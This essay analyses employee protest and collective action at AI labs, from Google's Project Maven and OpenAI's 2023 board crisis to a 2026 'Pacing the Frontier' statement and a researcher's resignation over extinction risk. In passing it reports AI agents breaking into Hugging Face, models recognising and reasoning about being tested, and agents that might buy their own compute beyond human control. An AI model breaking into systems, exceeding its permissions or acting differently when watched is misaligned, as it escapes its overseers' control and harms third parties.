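Employees who agree with each other may still do nothing, because each is waiting for others to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a crowd that might riot. His reasoning also applies to a lab where 100 people privately think the company is moving too fast.

Suppose each of 100 employees has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak out before they will. One has a threshold of 0, another of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first speaks out alone, which is enough for the second. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 have spoken. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would speak out and nobody would follow.

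The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet an outsider would think the first lab was in revolt and the second had one unhappy employee. Silence inside a lab is therefore weak evidence that its staff are content. A unanimous protest is also weaker evidence of conviction than it looks, since the last few people may have joined only because everyone else had.

An organiser can avoid this problem by collecting names in confidence and publishing them all at once. In the second lab, everyone would sign if the other 99 did, so a private count would produce all 100 names. This works only if people trust the organiser and know about the count. Managers can raise everyone's threshold by punishing whoever goes first, which is why Meredith Whittaker thought it mattered so much that senior researchers had not defended Timnit Gebru.

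### Google and Project Maven

Whittaker had helped to organise the best-known employee protest in AI. In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When employees found out, they wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asking him to cancel the contract. About 4,000 people signed it, less than 5% of the company's staff, and about a dozen resigned. Nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win more sensitive military work.

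On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended the following March. A week later Pichai published principles for AI, including a pledge not to build it for weapons. In October Google withdrew from the competition for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

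A small minority succeeded because giving in cost Google little. Google said the contract was worth $9 million, and its parent company took in more than $100 billion a year. Leaked emails showed, however, that executives hoped related work would grow to $250 million a year. The protesters also had a precise demand that Pichai could meet by himself, and Maven was worth less to Google than several thousand engineers whom rivals were eager to hire.

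Other contractors, including the data company Palantir, took over Google's work, and Maven grew into a major military system. The employees had changed their own company's conduct but not the industry's, as the replaceability argument would predict.

Even the change at Google did not last. In April 2024 the company fired dozens of employees after sit-in protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped the weapons pledge, which had lasted nearly seven years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI. Staff in 2018 had won a policy that managers could reverse once the protest was over and the company had more to lose by keeping it.

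### Five days at OpenAI

The strongest use of employee power at a frontier lab restored a chief executive to his job. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Unusually, the board was that of a non-profit, which controlled the business and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. Four of the six directors, including Ilya Sutskever, made the decision. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest the same day.

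By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might take those jobs unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

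Hirschman's theory explains why the threat was so strong. Nearly everyone had made it, and Microsoft's offer meant they could carry it out without losing a day's pay. The threat also protected the value of the employees' shares. Investors had been about to buy some of those shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. If employees instead demanded that a lab slow down, meeting that demand would usually make their shares worth less.

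The episode does not show that OpenAI's staff supported racing. A law firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal for the company attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, has since said that Altman withheld information from the board and gave it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes, and that the board learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. The directors told the staff almost none of this at the time, so employees had to decide whether to support a leader they knew without being told the details of the accusation against him.

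The episode does show that a board's legal authority gives it little power if the staff can move elsewhere together. The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have built much the same models for a company with no non-profit board. A board that tried to stop a dangerous project would face the same difficulty unless it could persuade employees that the danger was real, and it would have to do so while their savings depended on the project.

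### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society might therefore need the option to slow down, but competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow all frontier AI development. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

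They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They did not say what danger signs should trigger a slowdown or who should decide on one, and they made no promises on behalf of their employers or themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they did not want a pause but wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party's support.

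*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), records 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the total at 1,324 by 2 August.

Many of the signatories were senior. Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Jan Leike signed as an employee of Anthropic, and Sutskever, by then running his own company, added his name in the first few days. Two years earlier, everyone who signed the Right to Warn letter while still at OpenAI had done so anonymously, so the fear of speaking about the race had fallen.

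The signatories were still a small minority. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes estimates based on LinkedIn profiles that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is particularly rough because some of the Google signatories worked outside DeepMind. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, but its employees could also see that their chief executive had signed, which would make almost anyone more willing to sign. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed, an absence Mowshowitz called conspicuous.

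OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios. The Google employees who signed the Maven letter were opposing a decision their managers had made, whereas most of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories were asking a government for something their managers also said they wanted. The signatories spoke up without threatening to resign, and the people in Washington who heard them had nothing to lose if they all resigned.

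A reader of Mowshowitz's post thought this would make the statement ineffective. The reader wrote that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as the letter supporting Altman had, but that this one was aimed at a government reluctant to give international bodies any say over AI. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, disagreed, arguing that officials know they cannot judge the technology for themselves, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

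### Why they signed

The 1,300 signatories agreed on much less than their number suggests. Some wanted a slowdown soon. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

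Others were much more hesitant. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expected any attempt to control the pace to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but preferred a plan worked out in advance to one improvised in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, signed partly because he feared a rushed plan would give control of AI to a few people.

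Several described changes in their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of training Anthropic's models, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month and that he did not know where the acceleration would stop. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find. "Right now I kind of wish it was harder," he wrote. Both are capabilities researchers, whose departure would slow a lab, and both were publicly uneasy about making progress in their work.

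John Schulman, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic and then Thinking Machines, gave a reason that fits Granovetter's model. He thought the statement would help create common knowledge, meaning something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that once people at labs in both America and China could see that all the others also wanted to slow down, "that's when coordination becomes possible."

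The statement did this for researchers at American labs, but much less for the executives who decide how fast to go. On the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Competitors could learn more about whether Meta would join a slowdown from Zuckerberg than from Zhao, his chief scientist.

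### Diagnosis or excuse

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This criticism is hard to dismiss when applied to Amodei and the chief scientists, because they had asked a government to develop the means of slowing work that they direct. The economist Christian Catalini made the opposite criticism, asking why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Other critics suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would keep out new competitors.

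The signatories' wording is more careful than some defences of it. They wrote that companies are under pressure not to slow down alone, which is true and a much weaker claim than the iron law. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally", which describes what companies choose. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic went further: "We can't do this unless everyone does." That is right if "this" means slowing the whole frontier, because OpenAI and Google would presumably continue if Anthropic stopped. Sinofsky's answer does not deal with this problem.

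There are also good reasons to involve a government. An agreement between competitors to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, as Stephanie Chan of Google noted in her comment. Companies cannot inspect each other's unreleased models, and no company can negotiate with China. People who distrust the labs can hardly object to the reason Francesca Surraco of Anthropic signed. She thought the risks were too serious to leave to companies' voluntary commitments and wanted binding rules immediately.

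But labs can do a good deal short of stopping. Their leaders could have added a promise to the statement that they would slow down if named rivals did the same. Such a promise carries very little risk, because a company has to keep it only if its rivals slow down too, and those rivals would have learned much more from it than from a request to Washington. Lawyers might have objected to some versions of it. Schulman said he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved, but the statement doesn't require them to.

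Labs can also stop opposing the rules they say they need. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he says OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Its employees could have asked it to stop opposing audits. That demand would have been as specific as the one over Maven, and executives could have met it without waiting for anyone else.

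The diagnosis therefore looks honest, but the signatories applied it only where doing so required no sacrifice from them. Most had no authority over their company's pace, so signing was a reasonable first step for them. The executives have less of an excuse, because they could have offered something of their own.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, criticised the statement's text. Its opening sentence says that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers saying the same of a bridge when they disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. He still called the statement progress, and particularly liked its frankness about automation.

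Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that many people would not have signed if the text had said "stop". Because it said "pace", people who wanted a ban and people who saw no danger yet could support the same request. Organisers of any petition face this choice, since everyone is readier to sign a weaker demand. Here they got many important signatories, but no company had to do anything to satisfy the demand.

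### What the signatories did next

Some signatories soon went further than the text they had signed. In early September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that people could lose control of AI agents that earned money and bought their own computing power. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's essay appeared, and it announced on the day of the essay that it had built an automated research intern.

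Amodei followed that month with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He had decided this partly because AI was by then visibly speeding up its own development. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did, but left limits on speed to agreements among companies and governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, reported that work with the evaluators had begun and proposed legislation that would include speed limits. Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable".

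This was more than the July statement had offered, because Anthropic had accepted an obligation that its competitors had not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but notes that he was preparing to sell Anthropic's shares to the public and was "not worried enough to delay" the sale. Karpf's main objection is that companies should not design their own supervision. No single step by Amodei could have satisfied both Karpf, who does not trust the labs to act without the government, and Sinofsky, who wanted them to.

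Within weeks of the request for government help, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, without waiting for the federal government. The New York State Assembly (2026) published their statement on 4 September.

Amodei's November essay also describes a quieter way for employees to influence labs, through the jobs they turn down. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected that this was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is easy for a researcher with several offers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic,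 which would mislead the other companies about why they lost them. The method also depends on labs needing people. In July, Mowshowitz had urged employees to organise soon because he expected them to lose their leverage over time.

A few signatories left their companies, including Josh Engels and Sofia Liguori of Google DeepMind. Jacob Coxon signed as an employee of Anthropic and resigned six weeks later, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also signed but stayed at the company. He wrote publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

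## Why did Jacob Coxon's resignation reach so many people, and what followed?

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X, from an account with fewer than a hundred followers. Five days later, as paddo (2026) noted in *I Agree With Jacob*, the thread had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 complaint about OpenAI.

### How he came to resign

Coxon was 27 and almost unknown outside the labs. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal profile, quotes a former colleague who called him a "normal researcher". At school he read *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that uncontrolled AI could threaten humanity's existence. He won two medals for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and tried commodity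 trading. In 2023 he joined OpenAI through a six-month residency for newcomers to AI research. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before other teams train it to behave in particular ways.

Members of OpenAI's safety team were leaving in those years. Coxon noticed but was not alarmed at first, because he assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he thought was more open about the risks. Two months later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon reported similar incidents. In late August the evaluator METR reported that the break-in was worse than people first understood.

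Coxon took his concerns to his managers and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague at OpenAI, encouraged him to resign as they walked through the Berkeley campus. Kokotajlo's departure in 2024 had not slowed OpenAI, but two years later he helped persuade Coxon to leave.

### What he charged the labs with

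Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

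This describes the iron law as a belief held inside a company. If every lab thinks it would build AI most safely, each can justify racing as a way of being careful. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not accuse either company of faking its safety work.

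Coxon ended by asking other researchers to imagine what the next few years would feel like. He asked whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". His question assumes that researchers are replaceable, since they can call for different conditions even if they think a lab could easily do without them. Coxon himself said he was leaving the industry altogether.

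His testimony has limits. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, which fits his move in May. He had trained models but had never been responsible for judging their safety. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

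Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that Coxon's explanation of Anthropic's motives is an interpretation. He could speak with more authority about what he had seen and heard every day. He said that models now recognize when someone is testing them and reason about it, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. He also said that executives and senior researchers who chose their words to "sound sensible" in the press admitted in private to being afraid, a claim his former colleagues could have contradicted.

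### What his colleagues answered

Evan Hubinger replied that night. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said researchers had no reliable way to align their systems,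 only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". His account of the race closely matches Coxon's, and he was in a much better position to observe the safety work.

Lichtenberg describes Joe Benton as an Anthropic researcher and reports that he called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But Benton had quit the safety team in August, so only two of the three people who vouched for Coxon were still on the staff. Benton had also competed alongside Coxon at the Mathematical Olympiad. All three knew the labs well, but they came from a small circle with much the same training and worries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

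Hubinger also confirmed less than many readers thought. He agreed that the fear was sincere and the danger large, but he did not endorse Coxon's date. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", or by about 2030, while Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over those years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030.

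Dario Amodei then said, as paddo quotes him, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In the CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, broadcast that weekend, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks and that "we need to slow down". He also published his first essay on pacing, which left Anthropic free to keep building. Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger and the pressure to race, but disagreed about whether someone who believes both are real should keep working at a leading AI lab.

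### Why this warning spread

Better-known people had already said most of what Coxon said. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or joint statements of this kind since 2023, beginning with Hinton's, and attributes the difference in reach to a change in the audience. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was five months old and few people objected to the industry. By September 2026, at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, according to polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov. Data centres were less popular than nuclear plants. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. Two governors who had welcomed the industry, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had moved to restrict it.

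Public hostility alone does not seem to explain the size of Coxon's audience, though people who resent the industry may be readier to believe the worst of it. Coxon did not write about electricity bills. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by far more senior people, came out six weeks earlier, in July, when the public was just as hostile, and it did not draw a comparable audience.

The break-ins gave people something concrete to fear. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks they raised anxiety about AI to a new high, because the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. METR had also published its report by September, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had published his warning two days before Coxon's. Coxon wrote more plainly than the July signatories, saying that AI could kill everyone and that he had quit for that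 reason.

Mills reported more than 115 million views less than a day after the first post, about two-thirds of the total five days later. The Sunday television interviews and Amodei's essay therefore came too late to explain most of the reach, so the causes must be things that happened in the first hours. Kokotajlo and other people in AI safety shared the thread within minutes, and Hubinger replied the same night. Forlini thinks that reply helped convey how serious the warning was. The writer Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* that the insiders' replies shocked him more than the resignation. By contrast, OpenAI's leaders had answered Leike in 2024 by thanking him and defending their approach.

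The Wall Street Journal ran the story within hours, according to Hopkins (2026) in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, and Coxon began giving interviews the same day. Later that month the news site Pirate Wires alleged, citing unnamed sources, that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, had booked his interviews. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to a forum as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with the announcement. Pirate Wires said Coxon had denied working with any outside organisation.

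If the allegation is true, it counts against Coxon's candour but does not make his warning less accurate. Planning would help to explain why the story led the news, though a publicist cannot easily produce 100 million views overnight for an account that nobody follows. A researcher with one chance to be heard also has good reason to prepare for it. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos without publicity, and hardly anyone learned why for 40 years.

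### Belief that feeds on itself

A claim can also spread because people are already repeating it, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so each repetition makes the danger seem more plausible and leads more people to repeat the claim. Lichtenberg, who applies the idea to Coxon, stresses that a cascade can spread a true claim just as well as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right, or that he was more right than Hinton.

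In a related model, the information cascade, everyone reasons correctly. Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a warning. Each has a private impression that is right two times in three, and each can see what earlier people decided but not their reasons. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own impression. If the first two people believe the warning, the third should believe it too, even if her own impression is unfavourable, because their two favourable impressions outweigh hers. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a million believers may provide no more evidence than the first two.

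If the warning is false, the first two people will both believe it one time in nine and both reject it four times in nine. Otherwise their views cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The crowd therefore ends up believing a false warning one time in five. It rejects a true one equally often, which may have happened to some of the earlier resignations. If a hundred people formed their views separately and then voted, the majority would almost never be wrong.

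A trivial difference at the start can decide whether a post spreads widely or is forgotten, as in Granovetter's model of protest. Chance may therefore explain some of the gap between Coxon's 169 million views and the 1 million that Mrinank Sharma's letter drew in its first two days.

Coxon's story picked up errors as it spread. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, correctly reports that he spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the headline puts all three at Anthropic. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) wrongly describes him as a safety researcher. Paddo's summary states that Hubinger predicted a 10 per cent chance of extinction "this decade" instead of within the next ten years. All three mistakes made the warning look stronger than it was. View counts can also mislead, because X may count the same person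 more than once and people who see a post may not believe it.

Hubinger and Marks work on the problem, and Hubinger had signed the July statement, so their views did not come from the cascade. The opinions of a few informed people like them, and the reasons they give, are useful evidence about the danger. The size of the crowd is very weak evidence, and another 100 million views would not change that.

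### The charge that warnings are hype

Some critics think the labs profit from frightening people. On this view, a company that says its product could end the world is implying that the product is immensely powerful, which attracts investors. Coxon anticipated this charge by writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. Strict licensing or testing might cost a large lab little but put a small competitor out of business.

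His finances mostly count against the idea that he spoke out for money. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any shares vest, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Nobody has published the value of what he gave up, but under the invented package used earlier, $4 million over four years, two more months would have brought him $500,000. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he could still profit if fear of AI made investors keener on the whole industry. But he had just accused OpenAI of recklessness and hoped to see the race slowed down, and neither seems likely to raise its share price. He also gained fame, which is worth something, though with so few followers he could not have counted on it.

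Hubinger and Marks are harder to assess because they kept their jobs. According to Nolan, Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If the hype theory were right, its staff should have said that AI was dangerous and that Anthropic knew how to make it safe. Hubinger instead said that the company had no plan. Investors might still take this as a sign of how powerful the technology is, but few companies would promote themselves by telling customers that nobody knows how to control their next product.

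The two sides also disagree about what people in the labs say in private. If the warnings are hype, insiders should be calmer among themselves than in public. Coxon said they were more frightened in private, and Axios supports him, reporting that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly worried over months of conversations. But those people were talking to reporters. Internal messages would be better evidence, and Coxon published none.

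Researchers also had this fear before the share sales. In 2022 AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10 per cent, close to Hubinger's figure, when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The survey doesn't show that the researchers were right, but a campaign to sell Anthropic's shares does not explain their answers.

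The charge is more plausible against executives. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about $200 billion between them, according to an October headline in Fortune, so they have a lot of money at stake in how investors see the company. Amodei didn't have to give up anything that day by agreeing with Coxon, and doing so let him present Anthropic as the honest company in a dishonest industry. Coxon criticised the belief that only Anthropic can be trusted to run the race, and that belief is convenient for Anthropic whether or not it is true.

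Fortune also reported that Anthropic's share filing listed the end of humanity among the risks to investors. Both sides can cite this. American law requires companies to disclose serious risks before they sell shares, so the filing shows that Anthropic was willing to state the danger in a legal document. But companies are also harder to sue over harms they have warned about, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

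Regulatory capture fits Coxon's case poorly because he proposed no law, so his thread gave incumbents nothing to exploit. A lab that wanted to use his warning would have had to ask for rules itself. Some labs have asked for rules while opposing particular ones that would bind them, which is a good reason to examine each proposal for signs that it protects large companies. But self-interested people can tell the truth, so the labs' motives don't show that the danger is invented. The same caution applies to people who dismiss the danger. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes its money from the race, praised Coxon's courage but called talk of "armageddon" irresponsible.

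### A warning without receipts

A better objection to Coxon is that he gave nobody anything to check. Forlini complains that he named no dangerous project, no leader who had ignored a warning and no law he wanted passed. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no private information about them. Coxon also rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he only repeated in public what researchers already say to each other.

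Confidentiality may have stopped Coxon from publishing documents. But since he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, he may have had no scandal to reveal. He objected that well-meaning people were doing something they considered terribly dangerous, and no leaked email could prove or disprove that. Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. A warning without specifics is hard to refute, and after a few have not come true, people have some excuse for ignoring the next.

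Leike's complaint about computing power reached far fewer people than Coxon's resignation, but it gave senators a specific question that OpenAI had to answer, while Coxon conveyed only general concern. Forlini thinks Coxon's lack of detail may at least have made it easier for others to speak, because they did not need proof either.

### What followed, and what was already under way

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. President Trump said a capable president was a sufficient guardrail, and China dismissed the concerns as fearmongering.

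The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the thread with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one piece of legislation. That gives Coxon too much credit, because by the article's own account he "reignited" an existing push, and senators rarely draft a law in four days. Sanders had been working on his own bill before Coxon resigned. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced it later that month, and Congress had not passed it by early December. Cruz's remark is easier to attribute to Coxon, but Cruz did not commit to anything in it.

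In the days before 8 September, Sam Altman and Pachocki had already voiced alarm, and OpenAI and Anthropic had suspended some of their work while they investigated the break-ins. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that several lab leaders endorsed a slower pace over the following weekend. Coxon's resignation probably affected when they spoke and how many people listened, but it does not seem to have affected what they built. On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Anthropic went ahead with its share offering.

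Coxon later moved into politics. He appeared on ABC's *This Week* on 13 September and was due to speak two days later at a "Pro-Human Assembly" organised by the Future of Life Institute. The other speakers included Sanders, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, trade union leaders and an archbishop. The institute had been campaigning on AI long before Coxon became known, and fears about jobs, children and electricity did as much as fear of extinction to make its coalition so broad. Curi judged at the time that such alliances might never turn into policy.

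He then agreed to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, were also expected. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and the council subpoenaed Elon Musk's AI business, by then part of SpaceX. This reluctance does not fit well with the idea that the labs had stirred up the alarm to get themselves regulated, although they might welcome a federal law and still dislike a city's.

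The council was considering bills that would let people harmed by AI sue its developers in some circumstances and require outside checks on some systems before anyone could use them in the city. Menin's own bill would give whistleblowers a share of any fine an AI company pays for a violation they report. This is one way to reward people who warn about AI, but it applies only where someone has broken a rule, so Coxon, who alleged no violation, would have received nothing.

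Coxon's effect on public opinion is unknown. The data-centre polls came before his thread, so they can help explain its reception but not measure its influence. To measure that, a pollster would need to have asked similar people the same question about extinction shortly before and after 8 September, and even then Pachocki's essay and Amodei's interviews would make his effect hard to isolate.

His effect on colleagues is clearer, though small. Benton says he explained his departure sooner because of Coxon, and Hubinger and Marks wrote their statements in reply to him. Resignations are a poorer measure of his effect, because Benton had left before the thread appeared and Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October over a different issue. Coxon had asked researchers to call for different conditions, and Hubinger and Marks did something close to that without leaving. They were able to say publicly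 that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence and keep working there. Few employees of any lab would have risked such a statement two years earlier.

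## Can one company hold back while its rivals do not?

Jacob Coxon left the AI industry because of the race. The founders of Anthropic, the company he resigned from, had also quit a leading lab, but they left to compete with it. At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and seven of the group founded Anthropic the following year. Some of them had built GPT-3, the language model that showed how much a system could improve just by being made larger, and they worried about how OpenAI would handle its successors. Dario Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is of little use, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and prove your own.

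### The race to the top

Amodei hoped the new company, Anthropic, would change its rivals as well as compete with them. In his November 2026 essay on pacing, he describes how a careful company can start what he calls a race to the top. It publishes safety techniques that others can copy. Its good practices attract researchers, so competitors must match them or lose staff. It also tells the public what could go wrong, which helps outsiders judge the whole industry. If all this works, the world is safer than it would be without Anthropic, even though Anthropic builds the same technology as its rivals. Amodei denies that his theory means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

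He concedes "a real tension" in the theory. A leading company can do more to pull the others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz bases his objection on these admissions. He says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the company could set an example from second place.

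Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's example reduces the risk from AI or how much its competition increases it, but invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 30 per cent without Anthropic's example and 24 per cent with it. Suppose also that this chance rises by 4 percentage points for each year sooner that dangerous systems arrive because of Anthropic's competition, since researchers have less time to work on alignment. Anthropic then makes the world safer only if it speeds up the industry by less than 18 months.

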